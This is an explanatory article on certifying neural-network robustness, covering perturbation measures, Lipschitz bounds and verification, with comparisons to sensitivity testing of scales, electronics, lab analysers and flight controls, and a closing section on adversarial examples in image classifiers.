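# Robustness certification and sensitivity limits for neural networks in safety-critical use

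## What is a bound on a neural network's sensitivity?

Robustness certification means showing, before a neural network goes into use, that disturbances to its input change its output by no more than a permitted amount. The maker of a shop scale similarly shows that a warm room does not shift the reading by more than a stated amount, and the maker of a flight computer does much the same for electrical interference. Neural networks now do similarly consequential work, such as driver assistance, and researchers can state such limits for them exactly and, for some networks, prove them. An authority approving a car or an aircraft might still not accept the proof. People use "certification" for both the proof and the approval, which causes much confusion.

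### The network as a function

A trained network is a mathematical function $f$ that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns another list. A classifier returns one score per possible label, while a controller returns a quantity such as a steering angle. Training sets the constants inside the function, called weights. They stay fixed after training, so the same input gives the same output.

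The function consists of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear step, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

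$$z_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = z_1 + z_2$$

The input (0.5, 0.5) gives $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $y = 1$. In general, $y = 2x_1$ wherever $x_1 \ge x_2$, and $y = x_1 + x_2$ everywhere else, so the network consists of two linear formulas that meet along the line $x_1 = x_2$. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear like this, though a large one may have far too many pieces to list.

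Researchers look for bounds on a network's sensitivity because they often cannot prove that the network is correct. A proof of correctness needs a mathematical definition of the task, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Factorials have such a definition, but recognising a cat does not, which is why a network is trained to do it. Researchers can still prove partial properties of the form "for any input that meets this condition, the output meets that one". Robustness is the most studied of these, partly because it is so generic. For example, we can require that a slightly brighter photograph of a cat keep its label without having to define a cat.

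### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is a change to the input, such as sensor noise, a shift in brightness or a deliberate alteration. The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs for which a requirement must hold, and the tolerance is the largest change in output that the requirement permits over that set. For a classifier, the tolerance is usually no change of label.

A network's tolerance to input changes depends a good deal on which output is considered. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) studies networks that detect anomalies in time series for a space application. Rescaling the signal's amplitude by more than 2% strongly affected which class the networks assigned, but the networks were quite robust to the same rescaling when they only had to detect whether an anomaly was present, regardless of its urgency.

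Researchers usually describe perturbation sets by distance. The L-infinity size of a perturbation is the largest change in any single input number. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With two inputs, the points within L-infinity distance $\varepsilon$ of a given point fill a square, and those within L2 distance $\varepsilon$ fill a disc.

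Which of two changes is larger can depend on which of the two measures is used. Suppose a grey image of a handwritten digit has 28 by 28 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. A stray dot that turns one black pixel white has a size of 1 by either measure. The dot is therefore ten times as large as the brightening in L-infinity terms but only about a third as large in L2 terms, and a person would easily read the digit in both cases. Albarghouthi uses an L-infinity limit of 0.1 to express robustness to brightness. The images within that limit include the evenly brightened one, but they also include every speckled pattern in which each pixel moves up or down independently by up to 0.1, so the limit covers far more than slightly brighter or darker versions of the image.

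### Local and global robustness

Local robustness is a property of the network at one particular input $x$. For a classifier with scores $f_1, \dots, f_m$ it requires

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \Longrightarrow\ \arg\max_i f_i(x') = \arg\max_i f_i(x) \quad \text{for every } x',$$

where $\|\cdot\|_p$ is the chosen measure of size, $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the perturbation set and $\arg\max$ picks out the label with the highest score. For a network that outputs a quantity, the right-hand side becomes $|f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$, with $\delta$ as the tolerance.

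An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network's output wrong. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's label from red light to green light. The paper concedes that this example is arguably artificial, but adds that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs, including a speed sign on which someone had altered the digit 3.

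A local guarantee covers the neighbourhood of one input and nothing else. Proofs for ten thousand test images leave open what happens around the next image from the camera. Global robustness closes that gap by letting both inputs vary. In the definition that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, adopt, a network is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-globally robust over a box of inputs $\Omega$ if

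$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Longrightarrow\ |f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in \Omega.$$

The motivating case is an adaptive cruise control, which should not issue drastically different commands for two nearly identical traffic situations anywhere in its range. This guarantee is much closer to what the maker of a scale promises, but it is harder to prove because the proof has to cover two runs of the network for every admissible pair of inputs.

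The box $\Omega$ stands in for what safety engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), the declared range of conditions in which the maker intends a system to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. Makers state an ODD in terms of roads and weather, while $\Omega$ is a range of pixel values or sensor readings, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other.

A classifier that ever changes its answer over a connected range of inputs cannot satisfy the literal definition of global robustness. If a network labels some images "stop" and others "go", there is a boundary between them, and two images on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together and still get different labels. The definition is therefore usually restricted to confident predictions, where confidence is the top score after all the scores are rescaled to add up to one. An earlier version of this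 idea did not allow any small perturbation to change a confident label to a different one, even if the network was unsure of the second label. Athavale and colleagues found that too strict even for networks that seemed intuitively secure. Their variant requires two nearby inputs to get the same label only when both predictions are confident, which suits a system that hands doubtful cases to a person.

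### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant compresses sensitivity into one number. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \, \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ in the domain.}$$

A Lipschitz constant depends on how the size of an input change is measured, so it can't be interpreted without knowing which measure was used. For example, if $y = 3a - 4b$, then changing $a$ by $\Delta a$ and $b$ by $\Delta b$ changes $y$ by $3\Delta a - 4\Delta b$. If each input can move by at most 0.01, $y$ moves furthest when $a$ rises and $b$ falls by the full amount, which changes $y$ by $0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07$. The Lipschitz constant with respect to L-infinity is therefore 7. With respect to L2 it is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, since a total displacement of 0.01 in the steepest direction moves $y$ by 0.05.

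A ReLU network's constant is that of its steepest linear piece. The small network above has the pieces $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$. In both, moving each input by 0.01 can shift $y$ by 0.02, so the network's L-infinity constant is 2.

A known $L$ gives global robustness at every radius $\varepsilon$, with tolerance $\delta = L\varepsilon$, but robustness at a single radius does not bound $L$. For example, a network can meet a tolerance of 0.07 at radius 0.01 even if its output changes by 0.05 when an input changes by 0.0001, which makes its Lipschitz constant at least 500. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes controllers that were trained for the stricter Lipschitz property but could be checked only against a weaker fixed-radius property around the training points, because the verification tool could not handle a formula containing the distance between inputs.

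Classifiers can use the same bound. If the top score exceeds the runner-up by a margin $m$, and the difference between those two scores has Lipschitz constant $L$, then no perturbation smaller than $m/L$ can put the runner-up ahead. Repeating this check for every other label and taking the smallest $m/L$ gives a safe radius for the input. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses margin bounds of this kind, and its certifier needs only the output scores, not the input.

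### Testing, verification and certification

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks, defines testing as running a system under specified conditions, observing the results and evaluating them. Test results cover only the inputs that were tried. For the digit image above, stored in the usual 256 grey levels, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows more than $10^{1000}$ distinct images. An attack, which is a program that searches for adversarial examples, is more likely to find one than random testing is, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

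Neural network researchers use "verification" to mean establishing that the property holds for every input in the set by reasoning about the set as a whole. Under ISO/IEC's looser definition, any objective evidence that a requirement is met is enough, so a test campaign can count. The program that does this reasoning is called a verifier. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists a verifier's three possible results: the property holds, there is a counterexample, or the attempt was inconclusive.

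A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a genuine counterexample. The small network's true output range is 0 to 2, but the approximate method that Athavale and colleagues first apply to it gives bounds of 0 and 3. These bounds are sound because no real output falls outside them, and they prove that $y$ never exceeds 3. It is also true that $y$ never exceeds 2.2, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. One source of such slack is that $z_1$ can reach 2 and $z_2$ can reach 1, but never at the same input. A complete verifier would prove the 2.2 limit, though usually with much more computation.

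For safety work, soundness matters more than completeness. An unsound verifier can pass a dangerous network, while an incomplete one wastes effort and raises false alarms, which an engineer can sometimes expose by running the network on the supposed counterexample. Statistical methods relax soundness by a stated amount. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), defines them as methods that must, with a probability fixed in advance (for example, 99.9%), refuse to certify a non-robust input.

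Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have a robustness certificate of a stated size. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, a verifier proves local robustness at radius $\varepsilon$ for 60 of those, and an attack finds adversarial examples for another 20. Certified accuracy at that radius is 60%. The share on which the network is both correct and robust is between 60% and 70%, because the other ten correctly classified images were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. Li and colleagues describe verification as giving a lower bound on this share and attacks as giving an upper bound.

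A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof, or a statistical statement with a given confidence, about a function and a set of inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "certification" in this sense. Regulatory certification is an authority's finding that a product meets the applicable safety rules, and the product includes sensors, processors and much ordinary software as well as the network. ISO/IEC uses the regulatory sense when it calls verification and validation an important part of system certification in some fields, such as cars and aircraft. A robustness certificate can be part of the evidence for the authority's finding but cannot replace it.

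### Which changes are irrelevant

A network that outputs "road clear" for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero. It is perfectly robust, both locally and globally, but a car relying on it would not brake for pedestrians. Low sensitivity is useful only in directions that do not matter to the task. A function can be insensitive in one direction without being constant. For example, $y = 3a - 4b$ does not change when $a$ increases by 0.04 and $b$ by 0.03. Similarly, an automatic braking system needs an output that stays steady under glare but changes sharply when a pedestrian steps out.

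Real cars sometimes fail to brake when they should and sometimes brake for nothing, though the public record rarely shows whether a neural network was at fault. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a dummy pedestrian (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, like those on road workers' clothing, two of the three cars did not slow at all. IIHS does not know why. The US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

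A sensible requirement would have the obstacle output hold steady under mild glare and a separate "cannot see" output respond to severe glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based driver assistance software. The software allegedly failed to detect that glare or airborne material such as dust had degraded its view, and to warn the driver in time. The regulator's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the investigation was still open in July 2026.

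A single radius cannot express the requirement that a network's output stay the same under glare but change when a pedestrian disappears. In an image of a million pixels, mild glare that raises every pixel by 0.1 produces an L2 change of 100. Erasing a distant pedestrian who covers a thousand pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 produces an L2 change of about 16. Any L2 ball large enough to include the glare therefore also includes the scene without the pedestrian, and a network whose output must stay constant over that ball would have to give the same output for both. An L-infinity radius of 0.1 separates these two cases, but it fails for a pedestrian in dark clothes at night whose pixels differ from the road by less than 0.1. To get a usable perturbation set, engineers have to describe how glare changes an image, not just the size of the change.

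## How do other engineering fields limit sensitivity before a product is used?

Scales are the easiest example of how engineers set a sensitivity limit, because the limits are public and stated in grams. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body, writes model regulations for measuring instruments, which its member states turn into national rules. The model regulation for shop scales is *Non-automatic weighing instruments* (2006), known as R 76. Australia uses a modified version, NMI (2015). Some of the figures may change, since Delak's 2026 presentation for the US standards institute NIST listed R 76 as under revision.

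### Weighing instruments

An influence quantity is anything that can affect a reading without being the thing measured, such as temperature, mains voltage or tilt. OIML requires a scale to keep its full accuracy while these quantities stay within the rated operating conditions, which the maker declares. OIML calls an influence quantity beyond those conditions, such as a strong radio field, a disturbance. During a disturbance, the scale only has to avoid large errors that go unnoticed.

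OIML expresses most of its limits in multiples of $e$, the verification scale interval, which on an ordinary shop scale is the smallest step on the display. Consider a 15 kg scale with $e$ = 5 g in the medium accuracy class, a model that OIML uses in one of its own examples. Its maximum permissible error is ±2.5 g for loads up to 2.5 kg, ±5 g up to 10 kg and ±7.5 g from there to 15 kg. These limits apply to a new scale and double once it is in service. For the main influence quantities, the requirements on a new scale of this type are:

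| Influence quantity | Test condition | Permitted effect on this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −10 °C to +40 °C | Error within ±2.5, ±5 or ±7.5 g, depending on load |
| Humidity | 85% at 40 °C, for two days | Same |
| Mains voltage | 85% to 110% of nominal | Same |
| Tilt (no level indicator or tilt sensor) | 5 cm per metre | Change of at most 10 g when empty, 7.5 g at full load |
| Wear | 100,000 loadings at about half capacity | Change no greater than the permissible error |
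| Static electricity | 6 kV by contact, 8 kV through air | Change of at most 5 g, or an alarm |
| Radio field | 10 volts per metre, 80 to 2,000 MHz | Change of at most 5 g, or an alarm |

For the temperature test, technicians put the scale in a climate chamber at 20 °C, then 40 °C, −10 °C, 5 °C and 20 °C again. At each temperature they wait until the scale has stabilised, leave it for two more hours, then load it in steps up to 15 kg and unload it again. They need at least five loads, including the smallest and largest that the scale may weigh and the points where the permissible error changes. Loads of 100 g, 2.5 kg, 5 kg, 10 kg and 15 kg would meet these requirements. The test therefore uses about 50 readings to represent every temperature and weight in the range.

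A display with 5 g steps is too coarse for checking a 2.5 g limit, so the technicians add tiny weights until the display moves up one step. If it shows $I$ and moves up after they have added $\Delta L$, the unrounded reading is

$$P = I + \tfrac{1}{2}e - \Delta L.$$

Suppose at 40 °C, with 10 kg on the scale, the display shows 10,005 g and moves up after 2 g are added. The unrounded reading is 10,005 + 2.5 − 2 = 10,005.5 g, an error of +5.5 g. The technicians subtract the error at zero load, say +1 g, which leaves +4.5 g. The limit at 10 kg is 5 g, so the scale passes at this point. At −10 °C with 15 kg, the display shows 14,990 g and moves up after 1 g is added. The unrounded reading is 14,991.5 g, an error of −8.5 g, or −8 g after subtracting a zero error of −0.5 g. The limit is 7.5 g, so the scale fails by 0.5 g.

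The maker can now improve the design or declare a narrower temperature range, such as 0 °C to 40 °C, and mark it on the scale. OIML allows a narrower range for a scale in this class if it spans at least 30 °C. In a country that requires type approval, a design that fails cannot proceed to initial verification, the check that each scale undergoes before use. That check is much shorter, normally using five loads and no climate chamber, because the test results for the approved sample apply to every other scale of its type.

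OIML also limits how far the reading of an empty scale may drift with temperature, to one $e$ per 5 °C, or 1 g per degree for this scale. This is a limit on slope, much like a Lipschitz constant. The test doesn't fully establish that a scale meets it, because technicians calculate the slope between successive test temperatures, which are at least 15 °C apart. A scale whose zero jumps by 10 g between 10 °C and 11 °C and is otherwise steady would pass, because its drift between test points at 5 °C and 20 °C averages about 0.67 g per degree.

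In the radio test, the scale carries a single small load, say 200 g. OIML calls the change in the reading that a disturbance causes a "fault", and a fault greater than $e$ a "significant fault". It judges this change separately from any error that was there before, so a scale whose unrounded reading moves from 201 g to 205 g passes, even though its error of 5 g is now twice the normal limit for that load. If the reading moves from 201 g to 208 g, the scale passes only if it detects the fault and shuts down or gives a warning. OIML also excuses faults so serious that everyone concerned would notice them, presumably because nobody would rely on the wrong weight.

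### Electromagnetic fields

OIML's radio test uses a method from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that is used for many electronic products. IEC (2010) lists field strengths of 1, 3, 10 and 30 volts per metre and leaves a fifth level open for special cases. OIML chose 10, which is roughly the field from a two-watt handheld transmitter a metre away. The laboratory varies the field strength a thousand times a second to imitate a real transmission, so a nominal 10 volts per metre peaks at 18.

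The test takes place in a shielded room with radio-absorbing walls. Before the equipment goes in, technicians measure the field at 16 points on a square 1.5 metres across. At least 12 of the 16 readings must lie between the nominal strength and twice that strength. The tolerance is one-sided to reduce the risk that a weak field passes bad equipment, even though a strong one might fail good equipment. They calibrate the field for both horizontally and vertically oscillating waves, in frequency steps of no more than 1%, which takes about 255 steps between 80 and 1,000 MHz.

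A scale that passes at 10 volts per metre has shown that it tolerates that particular exposure, but the test doesn't reliably measure how much its reading shifts per volt per metre or how close it came to failing. IEC concedes that nobody can simulate and measure such fields exactly enough to quantify their effects, and the main aim is for different laboratories to get the same result.

Under IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2020), which replaced the earlier edition, the committees responsible for each kind of product still choose both the field strength and the performance criteria, so IEC does not set the tolerance either. The criteria commonly distinguish equipment that keeps working normally, falters but recovers by itself, needs someone to restart it, or suffers permanent damage. A committee might accept a brief flicker on a television but not on a patient monitor. If a product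 fails its criterion, the maker typically adds shielding or filters and repeats the test.

Avionics makers follow a similar division of labour under DO-160, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA. It covers conditions including temperature, altitude, vibration, power supply, radio fields and lightning. Each has severity categories based on where the equipment will sit in the aircraft, since equipment near an engine, for example, faces harsher vibration than equipment in the cabin. DO-160 supplies the test procedure, and the equipment's own performance standard determines what counts as a pass. Equipment that fails a category needs to be redesigned or installed somewhere with milder conditions. Separate rules cover its software.

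### Clinical laboratory tests

Other substances in a blood sample can distort an analyser's readings. Three do this so often that laboratories routinely check for them: haemoglobin from burst red cells; bilirubin, which turns the plasma of jaundiced patients yellow; and lipids, which make plasma cloudy. All three affect how light passes through the sample, and many analysers work by measuring light. Burst cells also release potassium, so an accurate potassium reading of the sample can be higher than the level in the patient's blood.

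The usual reference for testing these effects is EP07, a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). In the basic experiment, technicians split a sample in two. They add the interfering substance to one portion, at about the highest concentration they expect in patients, and the same volume of plain solvent to the other. They measure both portions several times and compare the averages. The allowed difference depends on how large an error could change a doctor's decision.

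Suppose the permitted shift in a glucose reading of 5.0 mmol/L is 0.5, and repeated readings of the same sample scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard formula for the number of repeats per portion is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.645)\,s}{d}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{3.605 \times 0.2}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 4.2,$$

so five repeats are enough. Here $s$ is the standard deviation and $d$ is the shift to detect, and the two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real shift of that size. The statistics are necessary because an analyser, unlike a good scale, gives noticeably different readings for the same sample.

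If the shift is 0.7, the technicians mix the two portions in different proportions to get intermediate concentrations. If the shift grows in proportion to the concentration, the simplest case, it reaches 0.5 at about 71% of the maximum. The manufacturer can then state that the result is reliable up to this concentration. Many analysers estimate how red, yellow or cloudy each sample is, so the laboratory can withhold a result when the sample is over the limit. A product that fails an interference test can therefore often still be sold, but with narrower conditions of use.

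### Flight controls

A flight-control computer repeatedly measures the aircraft's motion and moves the control surfaces to correct it. Corrections that are too strong or too late can amplify the motion and make the aircraft oscillate. Designers never know exactly how an aircraft will respond to its control surfaces, because the response varies with speed, altitude, fuel and wear. They require this feedback loop to stay stable even if the real response differs from their model by up to a stated amount.

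The gain margin is how much stronger the response could become before the loop turns unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle. The customary minimums are 6 decibels, which is a factor of two, and 45 degrees, which is an eighth of a cycle. If the relevant oscillation takes one second, a 45-degree margin lets the loop tolerate an additional delay of 0.125 seconds.

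These margins also say something about sensitivity. At the frequency where the correction arrives exactly reversed, the loop multiplies a disturbance by

$$\frac{1}{1 - 1/g},$$

where $g$ is the gain margin as a factor. For $g = 2$ the disturbance doubles. For $g = 1.2$, or about 1.6 decibels, it grows sixfold. A 6-decibel margin therefore keeps the loop from more than doubling a disturbance at that one frequency. It does not limit the amplification at other frequencies, and a loop can meet both margins and still be uncomfortably close to instability if its gain and its lag increase together.

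The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), or MIL-DTL-9490E, was long the general specification for piloted US military aircraft. Since April 2008, the department has reserved it for existing designs and referred new ones to the *Aerospace* standard from the engineering society SAE, which has a table of required gain and phase margins. Engineers first calculate the margins from a model of the aircraft at many combinations of speed, altitude and load. They then check the margins on the real aircraft by feeding small oscillating signals into the controls and recording the response. If a margin is too small, they adjust the control software or restrict the speeds at which the aircraft may fly.

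US military requirements also limit the output directly. An autopilot that holds the aircraft's attitude must keep pitch within half a degree and roll within one degree in smooth air. In turbulence of a stated intensity, the root-mean-square deviation may reach 5 degrees in pitch and 10 in roll. As with scales, the tolerance is much wider during a disturbance.

The best-known safety figure in aviation, the structural factor of 1.5, is a margin on the input, in this case the load, rather than a limit on sensitivity. Designers work out the greatest load they expect an airframe to meet in service and build it to carry 1.5 times that load without breaking. The factor does not limit how far the wing may bend, and an airliner's wingtips can rise by several metres in a test that the wing passes. A sensitivity limit would set the maximum distance, perhaps in centimetres, that a given gust may move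 the tip. Neither requirement implies the other, since a stiff wing can be brittle and a flexible one very strong.

### The common pattern

Sensitivity limits in these fields look much the same once we strip away the units. Let $y(x, q)$ be the output for a true input $x$, such as a weight, when the influence quantities have the values $q$, and let $q_0$ be their normal values. The engineers require

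$$|\,y(x, q) - y(x, q_0)\,| \le \delta$$

for every $q$ that moves one influence quantity away from normal, within its stated range. The ranges define the perturbation set and $\delta$ is the tolerance. For temperature and voltage OIML actually limits the total error, which is stricter in one respect, because it also covers whatever error the scale had under normal conditions.

The list of influence quantities is drawn up first, largely from experience, so it can be incomplete. Biotin, a vitamin that people take in large doses for their hair and nails, interferes with some laboratory tests that use the same molecule to bind their components together. Testing for interference from haemoglobin, bilirubin and lipids, however carefully, would not have revealed this problem. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration warned about biotin after a report that a patient taking high doses had died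 following a falsely low result on a test for heart damage.

The ranges depend on where the instrument will be used. For instance, OIML does not require a tilt test for a scale in a fixed position, but a mobile scale for use on open roads must have an automatic tilt sensor or hang in a gimbal. Makers have some freedom to choose a range if they declare it.

The tolerance comes from what the output is for, and makers then often have to divide it among components. OIML lets a manufacturer test the parts of a scale separately if each part gets a fraction $p_i$ of the permissible error and

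$$p_1^2 + p_2^2 + p_3^2 + \dots \le 1.$$

Typical fractions are 0.7 for the load cell, which converts force into an electrical signal, and 0.5 each for the display unit and the connecting parts. Their squares add up to 0.99. At 10 kg, where the example scale has a limit of 5 g, the parts may err by 3.5 g, 2.5 g and 2.5 g. If all three reached their limits in the same direction, the total error would be 8.5 g. The rule works only because independent errors rarely combine this way. A guarantee for the worst case would require giving each part a much smaller share.

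Tests usually vary one influence quantity at a time and keep the others close to normal. OIML makes this a general rule for scales and excuses faults that arise from several independent causes at once. With two influence quantities, the tested conditions form a cross inside the rectangle that represents the full range. The standard tests don't cover a scale at −10 °C on a weak mains supply, which is in a corner of that rectangle. The damp-heat test is an exception because it combines high humidity with high temperature.

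The design must stay the same after the tests. For scales that run on ordinary computers, a maker can satisfy OIML's rules by having the program calculate a checksum of its own code at start-up and stop if the code has changed. A scale with software seals can record adjustments on a counter that nobody can reset, so an inspector can see that someone has changed the settings. OIML handles fraud through these seals and criminal law. Its tolerances cover heat, static electricity and bad wiring, but not a person who searches for the one combination of conditions that makes the scale misread.

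A design change can require new tests, though usually only of what the change could affect. For example, if the sensitive electronics draw power from a computer, a new power supply for that computer requires new electromagnetic tests, but not a full repeat of the temperature tests.

### Why a few test points are enough

Testing a load cell at five temperatures doesn't prove how it will behave at a sixth, but engineers accept the tests because they already know a lot about how the device works. A load cell is a piece of metal that bends slightly under weight, with thin conductors on it whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch. Heat changes the stiffness of the metal and the resistance of the conductors, but it does so gradually over the range of temperatures in which people use scales.

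This knowledge translates into a bound. Let $E(T)$ be the error at temperature $T$, and suppose that its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve can bend, never exceeds $K$ in size. Between two test temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$, the error then cannot stray from the straight line through the two measured values by more than

$$\frac{K\,(T_2 - T_1)^2}{8}.$$

If $K$ is 0.01 g per square degree and the test points are 20 °C apart, that comes to 0.5 g. A scale that reads 4 g too high at both 20 °C and 40 °C is therefore off by at most 4.5 g anywhere in between. The tests provide the two end values, but $K$ has to come from physics, and neural networks have no comparable physics to provide it. The imaginary scale with the sudden 10 g jump passes the zero-drift test because the jump violates the limit assumed in $K$. Assuming only continuity would not rule out such a scale, since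 a very steep slope is still continuous.

Testing is even easier when the response is monotonic. If the error only rises with voltage, tests at the lowest and highest voltages give its exact bounds over the whole range. Physical knowledge can also let a laboratory skip testing some products entirely. In OIML's example, five scales with capacities from 1.5 kg to 60 kg share a design, and the laboratory tests only the 1.5 kg and 15 kg models. The 3 kg and 5 kg models need no test because they lie between these two. The 60 kg model needs none because it has no more scale intervals than the 15 kg model, its intervals are no finer, and its capacity is less than five times as large.

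Engineers use many more test points when they expect a product's response to change abruptly. A cable half a metre long can act as an aerial at around 300 MHz and pick up far less at nearby frequencies. This helps explain why laboratories test at hundreds of radio frequencies but only a handful of temperatures. Even so, a resonance much narrower than 1% of its own frequency could fall between two test frequencies.

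Testing influence quantities one at a time relies on their effects roughly adding up, but they don't always. For example, two radio signals at 900 and 950 MHz can mix in a circuit and produce a new one at 50 MHz, to which the circuit may be far more sensitive. IEC's 2020 edition adds instructions for testing with several signals at once.

In a well-documented flight-control failure, a Saab JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed during a display over Stockholm in August 1993, and the pilot ejected. The aircraft is unstable without its flight-control computer. Stability margins describe the response to small commands, and they apply to large ones only if the system is linear, meaning that twice the command produces twice the movement. The pilot's large, rapid stick movements drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, so the response was no longer linear.

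As an invented but plausible example, suppose a control surface can turn at no more than 50 degrees per second, and the pilot and computer together command it to swing back and forth once per second. The surface follows exactly up to about 8 degrees either side of centre. If the commanded swing is 20 degrees either side, the surface reaches only 12.5 degrees and lags by about 51 degrees of the 360-degree cycle, which is more than the customary 45-degree margin. Tests with small signals would not have revealed this lag. Swedish investigators found that the maker and the customer had known that large, fast stick movements could set off such oscillations, but had thought this too unlikely in practice to warn the pilots. Saab later added a filter to the control software to compensate for the lag.

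## Why do their test procedures not carry over to neural networks?

A laboratory can test a scale with about 50 readings because a scale has few influence quantities and physics limits how much its error can change between test points. A neural network can have thousands of inputs, and a change in any of them can disturb the output. The handwritten digit from the first section has 784 pixels, each of which is an input. Testing every combination of only the darkest and brightest permitted values of each pixel would take $2^{784}$ tests, or about $10^{236}$. Many networks take colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 inputs.

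Networks have an advantage over scales in that every copy contains the same weights, and weights do not wear out. But bounding a scale's error between test points requires a limit $K$ on how sharply the error curve can bend. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and the bend where two pieces meet is infinitely sharp, so no finite $K$ exists. Engineers also cannot assume that the output only rises with each input, which would let them test just the two extremes. Retraining tends to change every weight, so they cannot limit repeat tests to the part that changed, as they can when a scale gets a new power supply.

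### Random and worst-case disturbances

Suppose a function multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \pm 0.01$$

If no input may move by more than 0.01, the change in the output depends on which inputs move and in which direction:

| How the inputs move | Change in the output |
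|---|---|
| One input moves by 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| All inputs rise by 0.01 | 0 |
| Each input rises or falls by 0.01 at random | Typically about 0.01 |
| Each input moves by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign | 1.0 |

In the random case, each input contributes +0.0001 or −0.0001, and most of them cancel. The remainder grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is typically $0.0001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. In the worst case, nothing cancels, and the total is $0.0001 \times 10{,}000 = 1.0$.

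A million random trials would probably produce no change much larger than 0.05. The chance that a single trial produces a change of even 0.5 is less than 1 in $10^{500}$. An estimate of the L-infinity Lipschitz constant based on the largest change in those million trials would be about 5, when the true value is 100. Random trials can support a claim about random disturbances, with a confidence that depends on the number of trials, but they provide very little information about the worst case.

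Because this function is linear, testing one input at a time would reveal its worst case. The 10,000 tests would give every weight, and the sizes of the effects add up to 1.0. But in a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so the sum is reliable only for images very close to the one tested.

The square-root rule also holds approximately for real networks. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of it for classifiers whose boundaries between labels are nearly flat. They then looked for the smallest change that would alter an image's label, first among all possible changes and then within a random selection of directions. If the selection has 1% as many dimensions as the image, the theory predicts that the smallest change within it is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as large as the smallest overall. In four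 image classifiers, the average was at most 10% above this prediction. For a single random direction and a photograph with 150,528 inputs, the predicted factor is nearly 400.

This is good news if the disturbance is random, like the electronic noise in a camera sensor. Networks tolerate a lot of random noise, and benchmarks such as *PRBench* (2025) now measure robustness to random changes. But many disturbances are more structured. Fawzi and colleagues made perturbations by combining faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. These combinations span less than 0.5% of the dimensions available to an arbitrary perturbation, but one that was too faint to see still changed the label.

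### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed how large the gap between random and worst-case changes is in practice. They used an optimisation program to look for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and they found one for every image they tried, in every network. One of their digit classifiers misclassified only 1.54% of ordinary test images, but changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every image in its training set. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the same images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of them.

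Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the linear argument above as the explanation for adversarial examples. The argument also led them to a much faster attack. A program calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. On a simple linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though the digits stayed readable.

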